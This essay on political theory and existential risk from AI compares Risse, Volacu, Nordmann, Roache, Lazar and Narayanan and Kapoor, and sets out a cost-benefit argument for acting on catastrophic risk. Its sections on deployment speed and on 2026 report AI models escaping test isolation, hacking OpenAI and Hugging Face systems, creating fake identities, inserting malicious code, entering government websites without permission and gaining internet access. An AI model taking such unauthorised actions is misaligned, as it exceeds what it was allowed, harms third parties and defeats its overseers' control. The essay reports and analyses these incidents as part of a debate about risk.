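# The task of political theory: foreseeable technological change and existential risk from AI

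## What the disagreement is about

Political theory, including political philosophy, is the study of how people should live together under shared institutions: who may rule, what citizens owe one another, and how a society should share its wealth and burdens. Political theorists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far ahead to look and how much attention to give the worst case. Some think their job is to deal with likely changes and help democratic institutions prepare for them. Others think that human extinction, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own affairs, is too serious a possibility to leave out, however uncertain it is. Two passages from 2023 show the dispute at its simplest.

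### Risse's task and Volacu's reply

In *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, Mathias Risse (2023) tries to extend John Rawls's liberal-egalitarian thought to a world of machine learning and mass data collection. Rawls asked what rules free and equal citizens could justify to one another. Much of the book covers current issues, such as faked videos, corporate surveillance and who should control data. At the end of the preface, Risse says political theorists should "think about the topics that will likely come our way", sort them by the period in which they might arrive, and propose how a democratic society should prepare. He takes the periods from the physicist Max Tegmark. Life 2.0, which describes humans so far, can redesign its culture through learning but not its body. Life 3.0, which may never exist, could redesign both.

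Alexandru Volacu, a political philosopher at the University of Bucharest, replied to Risse in May 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere. By then ChatGPT had come out (Risse's example of a machine that writes is its predecessor, GPT-3), and the mood had changed. Volacu starts with an estimate by Paul Christiano, who used to run the alignment team at OpenAI, that there is a 20% chance most humans will die within ten years of powerful AI being built. The post also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI and neuroscience researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Volacu then quotes Risse's sentence about the task in full and rejects it, arguing that the stakes are "simply too high" for theorists to set existential risk aside and that they should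 address it directly, in their scholarship and in public.

Volacu sorts the work into three levels. The policy level covers effects that AI already has or soon will have, such as racial discrimination in predictive policing, algorithms that fail people who depend on welfare, and chatbots in schools and universities. Volacu thinks many political philosophers are well placed to work on these but risk underestimating how deeply AI changes problems they believe they know. The systemic level covers whether whole economic and political orders hold up. It includes how a society would cope if machines did a large share of its jobs better and more cheaply while the gains went to a small group of entrepreneurs, and how a democracy would fare against AI-made disinformation and much stronger tools of surveillance and war. The existential level covers whether the human species survives.

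Volacu also means the levels as a rough order in time, from short-term to long-term. This is the weakest part of the scheme, and it is safer to read the levels only as kinds of problem. Volacu partly concedes this. The existential level is "long-term" only by comparison with the other two, and the post cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that advanced AI is twenty years away or less, so even five years cannot be ruled out. If it could arrive that soon, extinction is no further off than mass unemployment, and a theorist who worked through the levels in order might get to the last one too late.

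### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If AI systems came to make every important decision and nobody could ever again switch them off or overrule them, that would be such a loss even if no one died. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. A large nuclear war is the usual example, since it could kill on an unprecedented scale but experts think it fairly unlikely to cause human extinction.

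Some scholars dispute the first of these definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which the podcast Hear This Idea quotes in *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half relies on a good deal of moral theory. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that the popular definitions measure the loss by the future value that would have existed, and they want scholars to state such moral assumptions openly. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because of the people it killed can accept the plainer definition instead of Bostrom's.

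*Foreseeable change* is change that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions, whether or not it is certain to happen. Seth Lazar, another philosopher who works on AI, calls the outer boundary of such futures the technological horizon. Deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person with the likeness of another, are a good example. When Risse wrote about them, most were pornography or attempts to discredit somebody, and the technology was still changing quickly, but Risse thought people could already see the philosophical questions they raised about knowledge and proof.

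Whether a development is foreseeable is a different question from whether it is likely, though the two are easy to confuse. A nuclear war next year is fairly well understood and, one hopes, improbable. Many people who think general AI (AI that matches human performance across most domains) will probably come have very little idea what politics would look like afterwards. Theorists who studied what they can understand would therefore choose different topics from theorists who studied what will probably happen, and the word Risse uses in the preface is "likely".

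Two more terms describe how capable the AI is. *Transformative AI* has unprecedented capabilities and rapidly changes almost every sector of society. A system that took over much of the work of offices, laboratories, hospitals and armies within a few years would qualify, even if good human specialists could still beat it at many tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every respect. It would outdo the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work, whereas a chess engine is superhuman at only one game. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is the subject of Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They also accept that it does not exist yet. Volacu's systemic questions depend only on transformative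 AI, so a theorist can study them without deciding whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

### How much Risse really leaves out

Risse's position is more hesitant and broader than Volacu's reply suggests. A reader of the reply could easily think that Risse wants theorists to consider only near-term, probable developments.

The sentence about the task comes at the end of a note on omissions. Risse first explains that the book has little on discrimination and inequality because other writers have covered them at length. Risse then admits that the book does not try to reach a "bottom-line judgment" about the existential risks of AI. Risse has not been able to decide whether it is right to call for a radical stop to technological advance or for a temporary moratorium. Risse considers the great dystopian accounts of technology "too bombastic in scope to allow for conclusive validation", and holds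 that technological advance will continue for now in any case, if only because of geopolitical rivalry.

Volacu applies the phrase about bombast to existential risk, but in the preface Risse uses it to describe the dystopias of Martin Heidegger, Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse, twentieth-century critics of technology who wrote about the whole course of modern civilisation. Mumford, for example, held that powerful elites had been organising people into one vast machine since the time of the pharaohs. Risse makes nearly the same complaint in the book's first chapter, saying that the "sweep and scope" of Mumford's theory make it hard to assess, but adds that readers should still heed its warning. Risse's only comment on the recent literature on existential risk is that the book touches on it now and then. Volacu's mistake is understandable, since the phrase appears amid Risse's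 reasons for giving no verdict on AI. It matters because the complaint is about theories that span all of history, and Christiano's 20% is not such a theory, whatever else may be wrong with it.

When Risse does discuss the danger from AI, the tone is cautious and fairly open. The preface introduces the *singularity*, or intelligence explosion, in which an AI smarter than humans builds something smarter than itself, which does the same again, perhaps very fast. Risse calls its possibility and likelihood "intensely disputed" and says that we are nowhere near it, but adds that we may be far from it only in engineering capacity and not in time, because a few breakthroughs could transform the field. In *Brave New World*, a post for the publisher's blog, Risse (2023) goes further and grants that present technologies carry "non-trivial existential risks" of ending human life. Risse also says there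 that philosophers should think about conscious machines before it is clear that they are coming, even though such machines might take centuries to arrive or never arrive. The last chapter of the book is partly about an intelligence explosion and the political orders that might follow one. At least one early reader, Michael Schefczyk of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, took human survival to be part of the subject. In an endorsement on Cambridge University Press's page for the book, Schefczyk writes that without the right political steps humanity might not survive the further development of AI.

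The view that political theory should study only foreseeable change is stronger than anything Risse defends. Even the disputed sentence is less restrictive than it seems. It begins with topics that will "likely" come and ends with changes that a democratic society "might eventually" have to address, and one of the two periods it names is Life 3.0, which Risse says may never begin. The restriction to foreseeable change is still worth testing because it is the clearest alternative to Volacu's view.

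Risse and Volacu still differ on the task itself. Risse wants theorists to prepare a democratic society for whatever the technology brings, including, in the most remote case, machines with which humans would have to share political life. Volacu wants them to treat the threat to survival as a problem for now. The step from Risse's premises to the task is also weaker than the word "then" in the preface suggests. Risse's own indecision about a moratorium is no reason for a whole discipline to leave the question open. Perhaps Risse saw this, because the book's *Epilogue* (2023) drops the indecision and reaches the same conclusion from geopolitical rivalry alone. But rivalry supports only part of that conclusion. If rival states will continue whatever anyone says, calling for a halt may be pointless, but that doesn't mean theorists can neglect the worst outcomes. If anything, a society that cannot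 stop has more need to know what it should prepare for. Risse also takes the rivalry as given, although whether hostile powers can agree to hold back a dangerous technology is itself a question about politics.

### Three questions in one dispute

The disagreement is heated partly because people conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether existential risk belongs to political theory at all, whether it should come before other work when time is short, and who, if anyone, has a duty to study it.

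Risse and Volacu hardly differ on whether existential risk from AI belongs in political theory. It raises the questions of who may risk everybody's life and whose consent they need, which are about as traditional as questions in political theory get. That makes it hard to maintain that human extinction is a matter only for engineers and forecasters. In a Cambridge dissertation, Hecker finds the neglect on the side of existential risk research. Its researchers call the field interdisciplinary, but political theory plays no prominent part in it, which Hecker regrets. The dissertation draws on Hannah Arendt, Günther Anders and Heidegger. A theory too sweeping to confirm may still help people see what is at stake in a risk to human existence, and Risse, who wants readers to heed the warnings, would probably agree.

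The sharper disagreements are about priority. A theorist can accept that extinction is a proper subject and still think that predictive policing comes first, because it is hurting people now or because theorists have more to say about it that is useful. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch complains that the schools of thought behind long-term AI risk get outsized resources, and defends a different way of setting priorities. Volacu answers that taking existential risk seriously now need not detract from work on the policy and systemic levels. This claim is about how attention works, and it could be false even if existential risk plainly belongs in political theory.

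Volacu gives several reasons why the duty should weigh on political philosophers in particular. Their field is fundamentally about the design of institutions. They are good at spotting objectionable practices and arrangements, which helps when policy-makers face a lot of uncertainty. Many of them are publicly funded, and most are free enough of economic pressure to offer a view independent of governments and companies. These reasons would support work on welfare algorithms just as well, so the case for focusing on existential risk has to rest on the stakes. Some arguments that philosophers have duties about AI don't concern danger at all. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue for a prima facie obligation, one that other duties can outweigh, mainly on the grounds that AI could speed up progress in philosophy.

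Volacu does not ask every political philosopher to drop everything else, and suggests that the duty may bind the profession collectively rather than each member. The profession could then do its part through a few dozen people while everyone else goes on working on voting or taxation. But each philosopher can then reasonably expect somebody else to do it, and academic careers, Volacu complains, reward narrow work on familiar ground. Two years later, in *Can Our Current Academic Model Go On in the Age of AI*, Volacu found academics "as a collective" to be "dangerously inert" about AI, although that paper was concerned with machine-written papers, not extinction.

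If the duty is collective, Risse did nothing wrong by writing a book without a verdict on existential risk, so long as enough colleagues address the question. Volacu's objection then holds only against the sentence in which Risse moves from discussing the book to discussing the task of political theory as a whole.

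## What can be foreseen about AI

Anyone who wants political theorists to keep to foreseeable change should give them a test of what is foreseeable. The test has to work early in a technology's development. As David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can change a young technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car worried a good deal about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, but smog became a worry only after planners had laid out whole cities for driving.

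The two ways out of *Collingridge's dilemma* are to try to see further ahead and to keep the technology easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes later. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts and preferred the second. This is good advice for most uses of AI, since a city that adopts a bad welfare algorithm can withdraw it. But nobody can reverse an existential loss. That leaves foresight or not building the dangerous technology at all, and the case for not building it also depends on foresight.

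### Nordmann, Roache and speculation

Ethicists had much of this argument twenty years ago about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Some were already debating immortality and machines that read thoughts. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) accused them of starting with what a technology might one day do, then dropping the "if" and concluding that the consequences needed attention now. For example, if medicine could ever abolish ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Nordmann accepts that conditional, but objects when it becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its success.

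Extrapolating from a trend makes it easier to present a speculative technology as foreseeable. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients using a brain-computer interface could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. At that rate of improvement, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led there, because spelling out letters by concentrating hard is not a slow version of transmitting thoughts.

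Nordmann also criticized arguments about AI. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as moving from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not". That is a little unfair, since Bostrom's conclusion requires only that the chance be too large to ignore. Bostrom's argument has held up better over time than Nordmann's criticism of it, though Nordmann is right that almost any assumption about 2050 could prove false, so this alone cannot show which topics are worth studying.

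Nordmann accepts some thinking about the future, such as work on global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also suggests a quick way to recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether it underwrites research that somebody is already funding. By that standard, human-level AI was a doubtful topic in 2007 but is a good one now. Seth Lazar (2024) wrote in *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* that at least five of the world's seven most valuable companies were pursuing it. Nordmann would probably still want theorists to question the companies' vision rather than start writing the ethics of the world they promise.

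Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In Roache's view, how speculative a scenario is matters much less than how much is at stake. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Judgments of likelihood are also less reliable than they appear, because they vary with how much people want an outcome and how familiar or controllable it seems.

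Roache is right that scenarios should not be selected by likelihood alone. But when nobody can say anything reliable about a scenario, its importance doesn't tell anyone what to do. Armin Grunwald, who has also written on nanotechnology, takes a middle position. Grunwald sees a place for speculation about future technologies, as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it gives them, but considers it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. This distinction doesn't settle the matter for AI, because the boundary between the two has moved a long way in a few years.

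### Lazar's four conditions and the horizon

In 2025 Lazar defended *anticipatory ethics*, the attempt to find the ethical problems of a technology before anyone deploys it, in order to shape it. Lazar thinks this work is especially needed when four conditions hold:

- technical progress is rapid;
- a discovery could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make it;
- the best and worst possible outcomes are far apart;
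- people have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar's evidence for rapid progress is partly technical. Older language models spent the same amount of computation on every word, however important it was. They also built on whatever they had already written, so early mistakes tended to persist. Reasoning models, which came into use in late 2024, can spend longer on a hard step and go back to where they went wrong. Lazar infers that two good reasons for expecting a limit to progress have become much weaker, but not that progress will continue without limit.

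Lazar thinks AI offers more room for influence than most technologies. An ethicist can advise for or against human cloning but cannot adjust how the procedure works. The designers of an AI system can change how it treats its users, and they base these changes on what they expect the system to do in the world.

Lazar admits that attempts to foresee the harms of technology have sometimes failed. Writers predicted that recommendation algorithms would show people only opinions they agreed with, that targeted advertising would let advertisers control them, and that AI-generated content would wreck democratic institutions by itself. None of this happened in the simple form they described. Lazar's example of success is bias in machine learning. Researchers showed early on that carelessly designed systems would discriminate against minorities, developers took some notice, and the harm so far has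 been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared. It is plausible that the warnings helped, but this is hard to check. The harm could also have been small because the warnings were exaggerated, and Lazar has no comparison case in which developers ignored the researchers.

To avoid bad predictions, Lazar considers only futures within the technological horizon. The AI must be a plausible extension of existing systems, and the society that receives it must be roughly the present one, with its companies, laws and habits. If theorists relax either restriction, they face more possibilities than anyone can reason about, and the only thing they can do about a purely hypothetical system is to stop AI research altogether.

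Inside the horizon, Lazar wants theorists to look for features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the society around it, instead of making *all-things-considered predictions* about how everything will turn out. For example, a theorist would argue that if firms release capable agents into an economy that large platforms already dominate, power will tend to become more concentrated, rather than predict that AI agents will hand the economy to a few companies. Designers and legislators can act on the conditional claim without knowing how likely the whole scenario is. This approach also answers Nordmann fairly well, because the claim remains conditional.

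Lazar objects more sharply that much of existential-risk theory is explicitly committed to *technological determinism*, the belief that one can work out what a technology will do to society from its internal properties alone. Some of the theory's proponents hold that, without knowing anything about the world into which a superintelligence arrives, one can predict that it will end human life unless somebody makes a profound discovery first. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view.

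This is a good objection to their certainty. It does much less to undermine the weaker claim that a system which plans better than people, and has goals nobody intended, makes a permanent loss of control more likely. That is exactly the kind of conditional hazard Lazar recommends considering. How much a technology's surroundings matter also varies. Institutions largely determine whether anyone fires a nuclear weapon at a city, but they make very little difference to the people near the centre of the explosion. Existential-risk theorists and their critics disagree about whether institutions would shape the effects of superintelligence as much as they shape the decision to fire, or as little as they shape what happens near the explosion, and calling a view determinist doesn't settle that disagreement.

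Philosophers have also challenged the theory's own assumptions. At the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, David Thorstad argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini considered recent criticisms of the main argument and still found cause for serious concern. Both assessed the strength of the argument, which would make little sense if the subject were too remote to reason about.

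### Three ways to theorise about transformative AI

Lazar defines transformative AI partly by how hard its capabilities are to anticipate in detail. To deal with this difficulty, Lazar proposes three kinds of work, each of which needs more foresight than the one before.

The most cautious approach is to take the future that a company says it is building and criticise it on its own terms. A laboratory might promise a safe superintelligence without ever having considered how a democratic public would keep control of it. Lazar thinks such a laboratory is already putting democratic freedom at risk, since a perfectly safe system could still leave citizens with nothing to decide. This criticism requires no forecast, and it is quite close to Nordmann's aim of judging a technological vision by the demands it makes on people now. However, critics have little to work with when a firm says little about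 its plans, and they will miss any hazard that the firm has not imagined.

Theorists could also ask which assumptions behind present institutions and theories would no longer hold with transformative AI, such as the rough equality of human abilities. They would then know what needs repair, though not yet how to repair it.

The most ambitious task is to write a moral or political theory for the transformed world itself. Lazar thinks this is much easier to justify if the theorist can explain how society would get there. For example, someone working out property law for a society that includes digital minds has more to go on if they can say how the minds came to own anything, which company or court first allowed it, and who objected.

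Lazar's method is harder to apply to transformative AI, because the horizon depends on holding society roughly fixed and transformative AI by definition changes almost every part of society. Lazar acknowledges this and says that with such AI it would be riskier to hold everything else constant than to let it vary. That seems right, but it means that the horizon, as Lazar defines it, covers the arrival of transformative AI much better than the decades that follow.

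### What changed between 2024 and 2025

A year before this defence, Lazar's advice sounded more restrictive. In the lecture abstract of April 2024, Lazar separated the risks of existing AI systems and their incremental improvements from risks that depend on a significant scientific breakthrough. Lazar wanted people to deal with existing systems first because they have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost, not because the stakes were greater. For hypothetical systems, Lazar recommended building resilient institutions and research communities that could adapt as knowledge grew.

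By April 2025, Lazar suspected that transformative AI was within the horizon after all, or at least that this was reasonable to debate. He saw a real chance of it arriving within ten years. If it did, he thought it would probably resemble current systems about as closely as R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Society would be broadly as it is now. The companies already at the frontier would probably build the technology, so people could influence it by influencing those companies.

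Lazar's test is largely the same in 2024 and 2025. Understanding still has to come first, and a system still counts as understandable if it extends what exists. Lazar's view of the facts changed, and therefore which systems pass. The standard for useful work did drop. In 2024 Lazar asked whether people could reduce a risk without sacrificing too much. In 2025 it was enough that philosophers could prepare something like standard operating procedures, general plans that people could adapt at short notice once they knew more. This standard is lower because writing a useful plan is much easier than making a system safe.

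The comparison with GPT-2 is less reassuring than Lazar intends. GPT-2 and R1 have similar architectures, but GPT-2 struggled to keep a short essay coherent, while R1 can solve difficult mathematical problems. An expert who understood GPT-2 thoroughly in 2019 would have had little idea what R1 could do. A similar architecture makes the next system easier to study once it exists, and perhaps easier to control, but it is much less useful for predicting what the system will be able to do, which is what a political theorist most needs to know.

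Lazar's 2024 distinction between incremental improvements and breakthroughs also looks hard to apply. Reasoning models arrived within months of the lecture, and it is not obvious which of the two they were. A theorist who had set aside everything that depended on a breakthrough would have had very little warning that what belonged in that category had changed.

A better argument for Lazar's later position doesn't require transformative AI to be likely soon. The plans that theorists write now may matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives in the next decade by familiar methods. If it arrives in 2070 by some unknown method, most of those plans will be useless, but the loss will be a few careers' worth of papers. So theorists can reasonably prepare for the early case even if they think the late one is more probable.

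### How quickly AI spreads

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-developed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people take it up, not as something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate, sets out the stages a technology goes through. Researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people and organisations adopt the products, and then procedures, laws and norms change to suit them. The last stages usually take decades.

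*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduced the thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less than most people think. They hold that this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside it.

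"AI as Normal Technology" sets its own limit on how far ahead to look. It argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like but futile to try to predict computers. It likewise describes a world with much more advanced AI and does not try to look beyond it. This is sensible if AI develops gradually. If it doesn't, what lies beyond that world could arrive before anyone has learned much from the world the paper describes. The paper acknowledges that its choice of limit depends on rejecting a sudden takeoff.

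Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about prediction is awkward for every side of this dispute. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast the years up to 2026. The two found that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate but that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. Few people expected chatbots to feed their users' delusions, and the AI-driven election manipulation that many expected did not appear. One forecaster's record is thin evidence. But people who tell theorists to keep to foreseeable change usually assume that the ordinary social effects of AI are the foreseeable part, whereas in this forecast the capabilities were easier to predict.

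In the latest version of the thesis, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more about the technology and announce a research organisation called STABL, launched in November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call advanced AI transformative, and plan to measure progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. They still think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of change more than capability will. AI may well find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials take years. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and also those critics of the industry who share the assumption and therefore put all their effort into slowing AI down.

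On self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced very fast. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is wise because a result like this can go out of date within months.

Lazar had already answered the original thesis in 2025, calling the speed of deployment the contentious one of the four conditions and accepting that some parts of the economy would be slow. But almost every organisation already runs on software from companies that build or finance frontier AI, and those companies can add a new model to it through an update. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010 Facebook could deploy a new click-prediction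 technique to 700 million users within months. Lazar expects an uneven pattern, in which AI takes over some fields almost overnight while others hardly change.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. Hundreds of millions of people can start using a chatbot in a year, while hospitals and courts take twenty years to reorganise. The historian Lee Vinsel, in remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds that people are fitting generative AI into their lives in the most normal, even boring, way imaginable. Anyone working on employment or education should probably expect slow change.

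The speed of adoption may be the wrong thing to measure when assessing existential risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and no customer or institution had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a model inside a company is already a kind of deployment. That would keep their thesis true as worded, but in a case like this the long chain of points where people could intervene is reduced to a few controls inside one firm.

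### Two cases

Applying Lazar's conditions to particular systems shows the difference between needing foresight and having it. The first example is AI agents that shop, book and negotiate for people on commercial platforms. Progress is plainly rapid, and the platforms can release an agent to their existing customers with an update. The outcomes vary widely, because an agent that belongs to a marketplace may steer its user towards whatever earns the marketplace most, while an agent that answers only to the user could weaken the marketplace's power. Legislators have obvious ways to influence the outcome, since they could require agents to act in the user's interest or require platforms to admit agents that users have chosen themselves. All four conditions hold, and the case is well inside the horizon. Theorists can say a lot about loyalty, power and consent here without knowing whether agents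 will be common in two years or ten.

Progress in AI is rapid, but nobody knows whether it will lead to a system that exceeds humans in every respect. The gap between discovery and effect could be very long if such a system has to work through hospitals and ministries, or almost nonexistent if it acts from inside the laboratory. The range of possible outcomes is extremely wide. The condition of influence is the difficult one, because it may hold only before the system exists, while governments and companies can still decide who may train it, what evidence of safety they must produce and when they must stop. Afterwards there may be no means of influence, which makes this the most extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma.

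By Lazar's conditions, the case for anticipating the superhuman system is at least as strong as the case for anticipating the shopping agent. But none of the four conditions concerns how well anyone understands the technology. The horizon does, and only part of this case falls inside it. Theorists cannot reliably say how such a system would behave or what life alongside it would be like, but they can say a good deal about the period before it exists, when identifiable companies under existing governments are deciding whether to build it. They can ask who should be allowed to make that decision for everyone else, which is a question about present institutions and would be worth asking even if the system never worked.

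### The events of 2026

Several things that writers on AI risk had described as possibilities happened in 2026. By August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models had tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. Because these were hacking tests, the number is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But the incidents show that existing systems sometimes take harmful steps that nobody authorised, and to that extent Nordmann's objection to the "if" no longer applies.

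One piece of preparation was also put to use. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defined levels of dangerous capability in advance and the safeguards each would require. At the "Critical" level, safeguards apply during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached that level in cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework is much like the standard operating procedure Lazar had in mind. It was written before anyone knew which model would need it or when, though OpenAI wrote it for itself and applied it to itself.

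On 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed both on 1 October, as described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thomas Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

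The pause is some evidence against the assumption, which Risse shares, that AI development will continue whatever anyone thinks of it. A leading company stopped for eleven days in the middle of a race. But it stopped voluntarily, no rival had to follow, and the company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. We can learn little from this about whether competitors, let alone hostile states, could agree to pause for a year, which is a much harder question.

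None of these events shows that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. For that to happen, a system would have to keep power while people tried to take it back, and every later attempt at correction would have to fail. In the public cases, people noticed what the models were doing and stopped them. This is only limited reassurance, because an incident that nobody noticed would not be public, and success in containing today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. The events make it much harder to dismiss one early step in the argument for existential risk, that developers can lose control of what their systems do, but the later steps still rest on inference.

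On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments of the kind that the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If developers cannot foresee their next model's behaviour well enough to write such a document with confidence, political theorists should not expect to do better, and they will have to decide how seriously to take the worst case without a reliable forecast.

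## The argument from the size of the stakes

Roache's reply to Nordmann already contains the main argument for working on existential risk without a reliable forecast, and Volacu relies on the same thought. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An existential catastrophe would be a vast loss, and nobody could ever undo it.
2. The probability that AI causes one is not negligible.
3. Political action can change that probability.
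4. So political theory must address it.

Most of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Whether politics can change that probability matters at least as much, because the value of a policy depends on how much it lowers the risk. If nobody can lower a large risk, there is no reason to spend anything on trying. The argument also needs a premise about what political theorists can contribute, which its proponents tend to leave unstated.

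### A worked example

The usual calculation multiplies three quantities:

*benefit = reduction in probability × people affected × value per life*

The value per life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and governments use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

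In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, a policy that cuts the chance of everyone's death by one in a million saves 340 lives in expectation. That is an average over a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 340 million people and a near certainty of saving none. At $10 million per life, the policy is worth adopting if it costs less than $3.4 billion, even without counting future generations or people abroad.

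Suppose the estimated reduction was a thousand times too large. The policy then saves about a third of one expected life, worth $3.4 million. If it cost $1 billion, the government expected $3.40 in benefits for each dollar but got about a third of a cent. Experience would not reveal the mistake, because year after year would pass without a catastrophe whether the policy cut the risk by one in a million or one in a billion.

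Being unsure of the estimate reduces the policy's value less than being wrong about it. An analyst who gives the higher figure a 10% chance of being right, and the lower one 90%, should still value the policy at about $343 million, which is a tenth of the original value rather than a thousandth. This is why uncertainty bothers people who accept the argument so little. It is also a good reason to be suspicious of them, since anyone can justify a policy by insisting that an optimistic guess has a one-in-ten chance of being correct.

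The estimate can also have the wrong sign, because a measure meant to reduce risk may increase it. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* mentions research into deflecting asteroids. Toby Ord, a philosopher who takes existential risk very seriously, thinks this research is a bad idea because the technology would also have mining and military uses, which are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. An AI law that slowed careful laboratories but not careless ones might also increase risk.

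Another problem is that the formula counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. It therefore omits half of what "existential risk" covers, the half that political theorists know most about.

### People alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate the risk that a global catastrophe poses to Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity survives. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a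 car accident.

Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, at a total cost below $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would lower the decade's risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount at 7% a year because the benefit comes late. This puts the total benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. On assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

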